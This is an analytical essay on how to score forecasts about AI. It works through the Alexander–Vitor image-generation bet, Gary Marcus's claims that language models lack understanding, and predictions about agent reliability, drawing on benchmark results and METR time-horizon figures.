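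On 1 June 2025, they would give these prompts to the best image generator either of them could get access to, with Alexander choosing which one that was. It would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least one of the ten was "correct in every particular" on at least three of the five prompts. Gwern would settle any disagreement, and the loser would pay $100. (The data-labelling company Surge AI later gave the stake as $3,000, but Alexander quotes the terms with $100 and asked Vitor for that sum at the end.)

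These terms are precise but lenient. If a model draws each scene correctly one time in ten, and its tries are independent, it has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Its chance of passing at least three of the five prompts is then about 77%. With a single try per prompt, that chance would be less than 1%.

#### A victory after three months

In September 2022, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed three prompts: the cat, the llama and the basketball. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had passed none. PARTI, another Google model, had passed two and got a third right in its eleventh image, one past the limit. Because Imagen did not generate images of people, Alexander had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots.

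Alexander marked DALL-E 2 more strictly than Imagen. He gave DALL-E 2 no credit for a farmer in front of a cathedral, explaining that he was "being unkind". He accepted Imagen's robot in a little hat as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer" and was prepared to "give it a break" because the switch to robots had made the prompt harder. There was a reason for each decision, and both favored the conclusion that Imagen had made a leap.

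Commenters protested, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI had his company's raters check the pictures. Ten raters judged each image. Nine accepted the best cat, but they split five to five on the best llama, whose bell looked to some like a globe on its rump. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Surge AI also showed people some of the images without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. In the published guesses, nobody mentioned lipstick, a farmer or a cathedral, and the people who saw the llama described a bell on its neck or snout. This check is useful because a marker who has read the prompt is likely to see what it asks for.

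Surge AI concluded that only the cat clearly passed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 245*, Alexander accepted that most survey respondents saw one or two matches, withdrew his claim, apologised to Vitor and added the episode to his page of mistakes.

Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, objected that Alexander had used five home-made questions, allowed ten tries at each, tested several models and then celebrated the best result. He preferred Winoground, a 1,600-item benchmark on which a system must match images to captions that use the same words in a different order, such as some plants around a lightbulb and a lightbulb around some plants. In the benchmark's original tests, no model did much better than chance, while people scored about 90%.

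Marcus was right that five questions can't establish a general ability, but this doesn't affect who won the bet, because Vitor had accepted the ten tries and Alexander's choice of model. In *Open Thread 242*, Alexander replied that he had claimed only "some evidence" that ordinary progress was enough, and agreed that Marcus had made useful points about how sure to be after five examples.

#### The long wait and the settlement

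Forecasters soon had to predict how strict Chen would be. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win the bet that year to Chen's satisfaction. The community forecast was 90%, but the answer was no. In January 2024, Surge AI tested two newer models with five raters. All 50 of Midjourney's images failed. DALL-E 3 passed the cat prompt with nine images out of ten and the farmer prompt with two.

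DALL-E 3 also came close with the fox. In one image the fox wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In another the astronaut held the fox, but people who hadn't read the prompt mistook the lipstick for a cherry or a tongue. A more lenient marker could have passed either image and ended the bet at that point. The cat prompt was also ambiguous, since the man could be the one in the top hat, but the raters agreed that the hat was more likely meant for the cat.

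By December 2024, a LessWrong reader thought the bet was won. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gives Google's newer model four out of five, with only the raven wrong. Alexander later scored an Imagen 3 attempt from that month at three out of five, because he couldn't see any lipstick on the fox. Three was enough to win, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm the result, so he let the bet run to its end.

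On 1 June 2025, a reader produced the final images with ChatGPT 4o. All five prompts succeeded on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander reviews the attempts in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* and admits that the judges now seem to have been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some scenes right "by coincidence".

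| Images | Marker | Cat | Llama | Farmer | Fox | Raven | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen, September 2022 | Alexander | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Imagen, September 2022 | Surge AI | Yes | Split | No | No | No | 1 |
| DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Surge AI | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Imagen 3, December 2024 | LessWrong reader | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| Imagen 3, December 2024 | Alexander | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
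| ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 | Alexander and Gwern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |

Vitor conceded but was unhappy with how Alexander had behaved. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* that he had adjusted the terms, claimed victory, retracted the claim and then claimed victory again, all without consulting Vitor. He agreed that this was bad behaviour and apologised. The adjustment seems to have been the use of robots in place of people. Alexander wrote in 2025 that he and Vitor had agreed to the robots, but in 2022 he had called them "not-in-the-original-bet", which fits Vitor's complaint better. The change didn't affect the result, because the winning model could draw people.

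#### What the bet left open

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. Alexander had described the bet in those terms in his opening sentence. Marcus suspected that the published prompts might have ended up in the training data. He asked the same model for a row of five characters, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times out of four. It did correctly produce a scientist in a nightclub with a red basketball balanced on a blue frisbee.

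In his reply, Alexander pointed out that the model also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty, so memorised prompts are unlikely to explain its success. He had already reported that it failed on a harder prompt, for a fox wearing lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. The two men therefore disagreed about what "master" meant, and hardly at all about what the model could do. The bet had tested only a lenient reading of the word.

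The bet also replaced the predictions that started the argument. Alexander had expected the problems to disappear in a few months, but by his own final marks, no model passed three prompts until about two and a half years later. Vitor had said that *truly* solving the problem was AI-complete, and getting three scenes out of five right, with ten tries at each, is far from truly solving it. Alexander deserves full credit for the bet, but someone grading the original remarks would have to deduct points for his date and give Vitor some credit.

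Marcus finished by offering Alexander a harder bet. He had found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, and he predicted that such counterexamples would "still be easy to find at the end of 2027". That prediction has a date, and an hour of searching could serve as the threshold for "easy".

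## Worked example: "will never truly understand"

Unlike Marcus's forecast about image generators, claims that language models don't understand what they write seldom have a date or a threshold, and many describe the present rather than predict anything. The heading is shorthand for such claims. None of the critics below used those words, so a marker should start from what they wrote.

### What the critics claimed

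In January 2020, Marcus wrote in The Gradient that current systems "can't really understand in a developing story, who did what to whom", and he called any appearance of understanding in GPT-2 an illusion. Sutskever had suggested that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding, and Marcus answered that "prediction does not equal understanding". Most of this is a fair description of one system, GPT-2, which scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had presented a month earlier. These statements should be scored for factual accuracy, separately from the forecasts.

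Marcus returned to the subject in August 2020 with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review, they wrote that GPT-3 had "only the dimmest sense of what those words mean" and that "you can never really trust what it says". That "never" is a warning to users of GPT-3 and doesn't cover later models. They made one broader claim, that more data produces more fluent language but not "trustworthy intelligence".

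The closest statement to a forecast came in June 2022, when Marcus wrote in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that large language models, unless somebody combines them with symbolic systems, are "inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world". He added, "If that ever changes, I can retire." This is the claim to grade because "inherently" and "ever" extend it to future models, though it is still milder than "will never truly understand". Days later, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he put the odds of reaching AGI and reliable reasoning by scaling up existing kinds of network at less than 20%, so he thought it unlikely but did not rule it out.

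The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more…*, doubted that larger models would avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis had found. He added that avoiding them wouldn't show that the models were approaching general intelligence. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) analysed in detail GPT-4's answers to 21 varied reasoning problems. Pinker's doubt is a hedged forecast, whereas Arkoudas's title describes only GPT-4.

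Marcus's 2022 claim could mean at least four things. Language models might keep failing the problems he had published, or they might fail new problems of the same kind. They might solve a problem and then fail a slightly changed version of it. Or they might lack some inner property that people have, however well they perform.

### The published problems

Alexander retested the published problems in June 2022, in the post that explained his bet with Vitor. He gave the newest version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that GPT-3 had failed, all word for word. Most were unfinished passages for the model to continue. The table condenses the answers he printed in Astral Codex Ten.

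| Prompt | Original answer | GPT-3, June 2022 | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Failed by GPT-2* | | | |
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | Five trophies | Three | Pass |
| Four plates with a cookie on each | 24 cookies | 4 | Pass |
| Keys left in a pub, and the owner goes home | On an "old genie" in an English tower | In the owner's purse | Fail |
| A bottle breaks and all the water comes out | A few drops of beer remain | A third of a litre remains | Fail |
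| Drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle | The drinker gets sick of it | The drinker probably dies | Pass |
| Dropping an anvil on a foot | The foot cramps | The foot bleeds | Doubtful |
| Language of someone raised in Mykonos | Creole | Greek | Pass |
| Language of someone raised in Trenton | Spanish | Spanish | Doubtful |
| Language of someone raised in Hamburg | English | German | Pass |
| *Failed by GPT-3 in 2020* | | | |
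| Cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it | The drinker dies | The drinker takes a sip to check the taste | Pass |
| A table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Take off the table's legs | Pass |
| A lawyer has stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | Wears the bathing suit to court | Wears it, but admits it is normally inappropriate | Half |
| Jack already has a top, so don't buy him one | "He will get a top" | "He will like a bottom" | Fail |
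| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's | Pass |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Somebody founds a cremation association | Ash makes it bitter | Pass |

Alexander counted between five and seven passes out of nine in the first group, depending on how strict the grading was, and 4.5 out of six in the second. He blamed some of the remaining failures on the prompts. For example, an American who tells another American that they speak a language fluently probably doesn't mean English, so Spanish is a sensible guess for someone from Trenton. When he asked for the likely first language of someone who grew up there, the model answered English.

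In 2023, a user of the forum LessWrong gave the same 15 prompts to GPT-4, adding only a request for short answers. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that the model got all of them right.

However, retesting old failures exaggerates progress. Davis and Marcus (2022) pointed out in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that Alexander could detect improvement this way but not deterioration. Luck also affects the results, because a model's answers vary between runs. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each of many prompts. If someone picks six that it failed and runs them again, it will pass about three without having improved.

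Davis and Marcus therefore reran their whole set. In 2020 they had run about 80 distinct prompts, most of them at two settings, for a total of 157 tests.

| | Tests | Success | Flawed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 71 (45%) | 16 (10%) | 70 (45%) |
| June 2022 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 8 (10%) | 32 (40%) |

The newer version gave fewer bizarre answers and kept to the subject better, but under strict marking it gained only five points. It also failed some questions that the older version had answered correctly. Asked for the number of frogs on a log given six, minus two, plus three, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

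A gain of five points is weak evidence for either side. With samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, and it is wider because most of the 2020 tests came in pairs. The percentages also don't measure general ability. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) explained that they had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on a text game that ran on GPT-3, and discarded the ones it handled well, keeping no record of them. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged researchers from using the set to measure progress. Two years later they used it to measure progress themselves, but only after Alexander had done so with six of its items.

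The marks also depended on the grader. Alexander gave half a point for the lawyer in the bathing suit. Davis and Marcus got a nearly identical answer and failed it because it also suggested that a court might relax its dress code in hot weather. They failed an answer about eating soup without a spoon, commenting that it was "fine except for the suggestion that you ask for a fork".

The prediction is still false if it is read as a forecast that language models would go on failing the published problems, because GPT-4 passed all 15 of the problems that Alexander's post lists as failures. But Marcus probably never meant to make that forecast.

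### Marcus's reply and Alexander's answer

Marcus agreed with Alexander that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, and that several of his own examples no longer made them fail. But he saw "zero qualitative change" because every category of failure remained: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and wandering into non sequiturs. Marcus wrote that the real question concerned "the replicability of the general phenomena", not the specific strings he and Davis had tested.

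People had recently discovered that adding the words "Let's think step by step" improved GPT-3's scores on some benchmarks. In his example, Davis added the phrase to a question about when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3 generated an argument that a new cow must be born, that this takes nine months, and that the dead cow would therefore be alive again in nine months.

Marcus also explained that he and Davis had been able to do little testing, because OpenAI had never given them proper access and they relied on a volunteer to run about 150 examples. He offered to bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, the two of them would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

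Alexander declined because he expected them to find plenty too. He replied that each generation of models solved more problems than the last, and that Marcus couldn't name a kind of problem that every future model would fail. He saw nothing in GPT-3 to show that the improvement would stop short of human level. He had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. She also made silly mistakes, and he doubted that she was missing a separate faculty for modelling the world.

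Alexander had already granted that fixing a program's specific failures proves little about whether it understands. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, couldn't keep track of a conversation, so if someone typed "Hello" an hour in, it would greet them and start again. A programmer could fix that, but the improved ELIZA would still be nothing like a human mind.

So both men expected GPT-4 to be better than GPT-3 but still make absurd mistakes. They disagreed about whether the mistakes came from a defect that more scale would never fix. Marcus's proposed bet couldn't have settled this, because he would have won it whichever of them was right.

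### When test items leak

Marcus also suggested in his reply that OpenAI might have trained newer models on his published examples. Outsiders couldn't check this because the company kept its training data secret, but others had already wondered about it. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a question about a strange correlation, to which GPT-3 had previously given a series of different, absurd explanations but now gave the same sensible answer every time, "There is no known reason for this correlation." The repeated answer looks like a patch, though OpenAI might also have made the model generally less likely to invent explanations.

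Alexander tried to rule this out by giving the model a similar problem of his own alongside each of Marcus's, and he found no sign of cheating. Commenters on the GPT-4 retest still disagreed. One strongly suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on the famous prompts. Another pointed out that the blog posts about them contain GPT-3's wrong answers and no better ones, so a model that only stitched together text from the web should have learned to repeat the mistakes. Marcus and Davis had described GPT-3 as cutting and pasting, but working out the right answer from a post that mocks the wrong one would take more than that. Someone also reworded a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well. Memorised answers would be a poor explanation for that result, though two prompts are a tiny sample.

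A second difficulty is that outsiders can't always tell which models Marcus's forecast covers. It exempts language models that somebody has combined with symbolic systems, but companies may keep their designs secret. In *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, Marcus complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the model's architecture or training data, so outsiders couldn't explain its successes or predict its failures. Before looking at results, the marker needs a rule for which systems count. A workable rule is to count any system that its maker presents as a language model, and to record separately whether it could run programs while it answered.

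### New problems of the same kind

To test the reading about new problems, a marker could ask someone who hasn't seen the models' answers to write new prompts in Marcus and Davis's categories, about as hard as the old ones. The best current model and a group of ordinary adults would then answer them. The forecast holds if the model does clearly worse than the adults. Without the human group, a marker could take any mistake by the model as a lack of understanding.

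Fresh problems can mislead if they accidentally test something else. In 2023 Marcus noticed that GPT-4 made errors when people asked for the third word or third letter of something, and he doubted that anyone could align a system "that cannot understand the word 'third'". But a commenter reported that GPT-4 could give the third digit of the third three-digit prime (7, from 107) and pick out the third item in a list. Language models process text in chunks often longer than one letter, so spelling puzzles are hard for them whether or not they understand the word "third".

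In July 2025, Marcus cited poor scores on ARC-AGI-2 as well as the image prompts that ChatGPT 4o had failed. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-2*, reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026 (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

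Marcus himself offered the coloured-grid puzzles as evidence that models couldn't put parts together into wholes, and the best model now solves nearly all of them. Together with the results from the reworded prompts and Alexander's matched ones, that seems enough to mark this reading false. But the puzzles are very different from everyday situations involving cows or dinner parties, and the direct evidence on such situations is thin. A few dozen new prompts would improve it a great deal with very little work.

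### Small changes

Many of Marcus's early complaints were about unstable answers. When a prompt said that a man came from Delphi and that Delphi is in Greece, GPT-2 gave his language variously as Greek, Latin or "Coptic Arabic". GPT-3 continued a story about someone drinking cranberry and grape juice by saying that the drinker died, but it called the mixture safe when Marcus and Davis rewrote the prompt as a long multiple-choice question. They argued in MIT Technology Review that "you have no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work. This was their reply to the optimistic reading that the model could have answered correctly all along and the first wording was at fault.

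People are usually more consistent than this, which is why a short exam can show that a student understands a subject. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalised this idea in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Let f\* be the correct interpretation of a concept, a function that labels every possible example valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any human interpretation f that agrees with f\* on all of S must equal f\*. A good definition is a common keystone, since someone who can define a haiku can normally recognise one. A model has "potemkin understanding" if its answers match f\* on the whole keystone but differ from f\* on some other examples.

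The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote a verse that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that it didn't. Overall, the models failed 40% of the tasks that required producing an example and 40% of those that required editing one. The published failure rate for judging whether an example was valid is 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1. This means the models got about 27.5% of these yes-or-no questions wrong.

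Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models had a mistaken but stable idea of a concept or no stable idea at all. They had each model write an example or a counterexample and then classify it in a separate query. With the same scaling undone, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, with rates of 32% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. In a harder procedure, models wrote new questions on topics they had just got right, answered them, and graded the answers. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, and o3-mini did no better than average. Claude, for example, correctly concluded that the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins, then disagreed with its own answer.

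This is good evidence that the models of 2024 and early 2025 were brittle, but the definition is demanding. A model counts as not understanding a concept if it misjudges a single example, and the definition rests on the assumption that people who pass the keystone make no such mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues supported that assumption with examples of errors that no informed person would make, but did not measure how often people fail the same tasks.

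*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) finds the same weakness, but less uniformly. It compares how well models recognise what a character thinks or knows with how well they apply that information. On one benchmark, Meta's Llama recognised mental states 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. On a second, the gaps ranged from slightly below zero to 8.5 percentage points. On a third, a Qwen model did 7.3 points better on questions about how mental states change than on questions about what they are. Interventions such as asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap, so at least some failures came from models not using an ability they had.

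Language models playing poker show a related fault. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), three models, including DeepSeek-Reasoner, almost always acted on their stated conclusions, but those conclusions followed less reliably from their reasoning. The mix of errors differed between models.

A marker could assess this reading by taking problems a model solves, rewording them or asking for the same knowledge in another form, and checking whether the model still succeeds as often as people do after the same changes. On the evidence so far, the forecast of brittleness has come true, but none of these figures comes from a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra, and one strong model that held up as well as people do would reverse the mark.

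### The inner property

Some of Marcus's claims are about more than a model's behavior. He wrote in 2022 that bigger training sets "still don't convey genuine comprehension" and called the newer models' improvement "richer parroting". If a model could pass every test and still be parroting, no result would count against the claim. Alexander allowed in Astral Codex Ten that people might have a quality GPT models lack, but argued that Marcus's examples didn't bear on this "hidden quality", because each new model corrected the earlier failures.

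Alexander doubts that any such quality exists. Three years later, he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that systems move from matching shallow patterns to matching deeper ones, and that once the patterns are as deep as those people can match, "we call that 'real understanding'". If he is right, this reading adds nothing to the ones about behaviour. A marker shouldn't assume that he is, since that would settle the dispute by definition. But the critic shouldn't get credit just because nobody has demonstrated the missing property, so the fair mark for this reading is "unscoreable".

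That would change if the critic named something that a model without the property could never do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Marcus for tasks that GPT-3 did badly and that GPT-10 would also do badly if nobody added new ideas. Marcus replied that he would post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 could read whole novels and watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters' conflicts and motives, and "tell us when to laugh". A marker could test the last part by comparing the moments the model picks in an unreleased comedy with the moments when an audience laughs.

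Marcus made this promise only for a model "just like GPT-3, no extra bells and whistles, just bigger". The leading models of 2026 have many additions, including training to reason at length. If one of them passed the comedy test, he could fairly attribute its success to the additions. The promise tests his view of scale, but a marker can't use it to detect genuine comprehension in the models that exist.

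### Marking "never" separately

One success refutes a "never" claim, but no number of failures confirms it, so the marker should split the claim at the date of marking. The marker can determine whether any language model had the ability by December 2026, and the truth credit comes from that part. The part about later years is either refuted or still open.

The credit for such a claim can fall at later markings, but it can't rise unless someone corrects the evidence. A success must therefore mean that one model meets the whole standard set for a reading. GPT-3 answered 71 of the 157 tests acceptably in 2020, but none of those answers refuted the claim on its own. Later backsliding doesn't cancel a success. If GPT-4's successor had failed two of the 15 published prompts, the forecast about those prompts would still be false, though the relapse would be evidence of brittleness. The confidence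 that "never" expresses affects how much the claim should weigh in a predictor's record, but not whether it came true.

### The score

The weights below are illustrative. In a real exercise, someone who hadn't seen the results would set them. They are based on the June 2022 text. In the sentence before his claim, Marcus dismissed the specific strings, so the published problems get almost no weight. He stressed the general kinds of failure most, then the complaint that such systems "aren't stable or trustworthy". The inner property gets the remaining 0.20. It can't be scored, so the calculation leaves it out, and s is 0.35/0.80, or about 0.44. If it could be scored, s would fall between 0.35 and 0.55.

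Two of the marks affect s far more than that range does. If the best models still couldn't solve new everyday problems, s would rise to 0.94, and if one of those models were as consistent as people under small changes, s would fall to 0.

| Reading: language models will… | Weight | Result by December 2026 | "Never" | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep failing the published problems | 0.05 | 0 | Refuted | 0 |
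| fail new problems of the same kind | 0.40 | 0, on thin direct evidence | Refuted, on the same evidence | 0 |
| fail when someone changes a problem slightly | 0.35 | 1, with the strongest models untested | Open | 0.35 |
| lack an inner property, whatever they do | 0.20 | Unscoreable | Unscoreable | Left out |
| Truth credit (s) | 0.80 scoreable | | | 0.35/0.80 = 0.44 |

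## Worked example: "will remain unreliable"

Marcus's predictions for 2025 have a deadline, which claims about understanding usually lack. Under the heading "High confidence", he wrote that "the lack of reliability will continue to haunt generative AI", and he used the same phrase for hallucinations and "reasoning flubs". A fourth prediction was about agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, such as booking a trip or fixing a bug. He expected endless hype about them but thought they would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". At the end of the year, he wrote that language models "still aren't reliable" and that agents weren't reliable either. He counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, apparently including these four.

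Hallucinations and reasoning mistakes are the main ways a language model can be unreliable, so the general entry adds little to the two specific ones and should share their credit. None of the four entries is a "never" claim. In the same post, Marcus wrote that AI would "presumably solve all of these someday", referring to weaknesses he had pointed out for years.

### What "unreliable" could mean

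On an any-error reading, the systems are unreliable if they still make mistakes. On an error-rate reading, they are unreliable if they fail more often than a given rate on a given kind of task. On a hand-over reading, they are unreliable if people still have to check the systems' work before using it.

Marcus's prediction could hardly have failed under the any-error reading. A chatbot that answered a billion questions a day and got only one in a million wrong would still make a thousand mistakes a day. The reading deserves some weight anyway, because "haunt" can mean just that mistakes keep turning up. But it fits "far from reliable" badly, since people wouldn't describe an accountant who makes one slip a year that way.

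The error-rate reading is the most informative, but Marcus named no rate, so the marker has to supply one. The hand-over reading is closest to what most users care about, but it can mislead because people may check work that doesn't need checking. Companies also review code written by their human programmers, without concluding that those programmers are far from reliable.

The exception for "very narrow use cases" also needs a definition, because otherwise any success could be called narrow after the fact. One workable rule is to count a single repeated task, such as making a basic chart, as narrow, but not a whole occupation, such as programming.

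### What a usable criterion has to fix

The choice of tasks alone can decide the verdict. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs and, in the same period, 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

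The choice of system matters as much. ORGWorld, a benchmark of simulated nine-hour workdays, tested 18 models on changing office duties. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models stayed below 20%. The term "generative AI" covers all 18. The best publicly sold system seems the right one to use, since one reliable agent would refute a claim that agents are far from reliable, but using a typical product would also be defensible.

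How good a success rate is depends on what the agent is used for. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, but unacceptable if nobody does. American aviation regulators set a far stricter target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The severity of failures also matters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, a difference that an average success rate hides.

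The number of attempts matters as much here as it did in Alexander's bet with Vitor. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent try has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (pass@5), but only a 59% chance of succeeding on all five (pass^5). Claims about reliability should be judged by pass^5, since it measures consistent success.

The available tools need to be held constant because a model that can browse the web and run code performs differently from one that can't. Rabanser and colleagues tested each model on each benchmark with a single "scaffold", the surrounding program that supplies its tools, and warn that other scaffolds could give quite different results.

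It is easy to forget to compare the models with people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by the average time skilled people take when they complete it successfully. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the models' results by 28 to 47%.

A benchmark's answer key can be wrong. One of the benchmarks Rabanser and colleagues used, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, and earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Accuracy rose significantly when the team kept only the 26 sound tasks. A marker relying on all 50 would have counted the benchmark's errors as failures by the agents.

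In this example, the error-rate reading holds if the best public agent finishes fewer than 80% of tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent gets one attempt at each task, with the usual tools and no help. The two-hour task length provides the comparison with humans. The 80% threshold is arbitrary, but several organisations publish figures at that level, so readers can check it.

### How small errors add up

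A long task can fail at any step. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't repair a mistake, its chance of completing n steps is

P = pⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails almost two out of three 100-step tasks, even though 99% sounds reliable. This is partly why critics and boosters can look at the same system and both feel vindicated. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a thousand barely shows on a test of short questions, but it turns an agent that usually fails at long tasks into one that usually succeeds. To finish 80% of 100-step tasks, an agent needs a success rate of about 99.8% per step.

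Real agents break both assumptions. Many notice when a program crashes and try again, and an agent that repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes raises its success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%. But one misunderstanding at the start can spoil all the later work, however well the agent carries out each step.

A marker can compare the formula's prediction with data. If errors occurred at a constant rate per minute of work, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would be about 32% (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) of the length at which it succeeds half the time.

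### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR publishes both lengths. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Applied to the 50% figure, the constant-error formula would have given an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR put its 80% horizon at about an hour.

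So the gap is wider than accumulating slips would produce. A natural explanation is that length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model, since models fail some short tasks and complete some long ones. An employer would find this more annoying than slips that build up over a long task, because giving the agent shorter jobs doesn't fully solve it.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is between GPT-5's and Opus 4.6's, the 80% horizon would now be roughly two to five hours. This is a rough calculation from older models, not a METR measurement.

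These numbers are less certain than they look. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide partly because METR had few very long tasks. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

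Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans about 2 to 30 minutes barely get harder for AI as they get longer. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in this range, so a small change in its success rate can shift the horizon by many minutes.

Anyone who thinks 80% is a feeble standard for reliability will want the 99% horizon. METR doesn't report one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a METR page, explains that measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extrapolation gives an idea of the size. Suppose the success rate follows the curve

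P = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

where t is the length of the task and T is the 50% horizon. GPT-5's two horizons give a β of about 0.8, and its 99% horizon comes out at about half a minute. Fithian's flat stretch is a reason not to trust that figure. Still, it shows how the same model could have a horizon of two hours in a booster's chart and of seconds in a critic's complaint.

METR's main tasks also have answers that a computer can check, unlike most work. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result rather than just whether it passes automatic tests. The November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than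 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Reliability on real work

OpenAI's internal figures come closest to directly testing the error-rate reading on real work. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23% without human intervention in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Both shares rose quickly but were still well below 80% in October.

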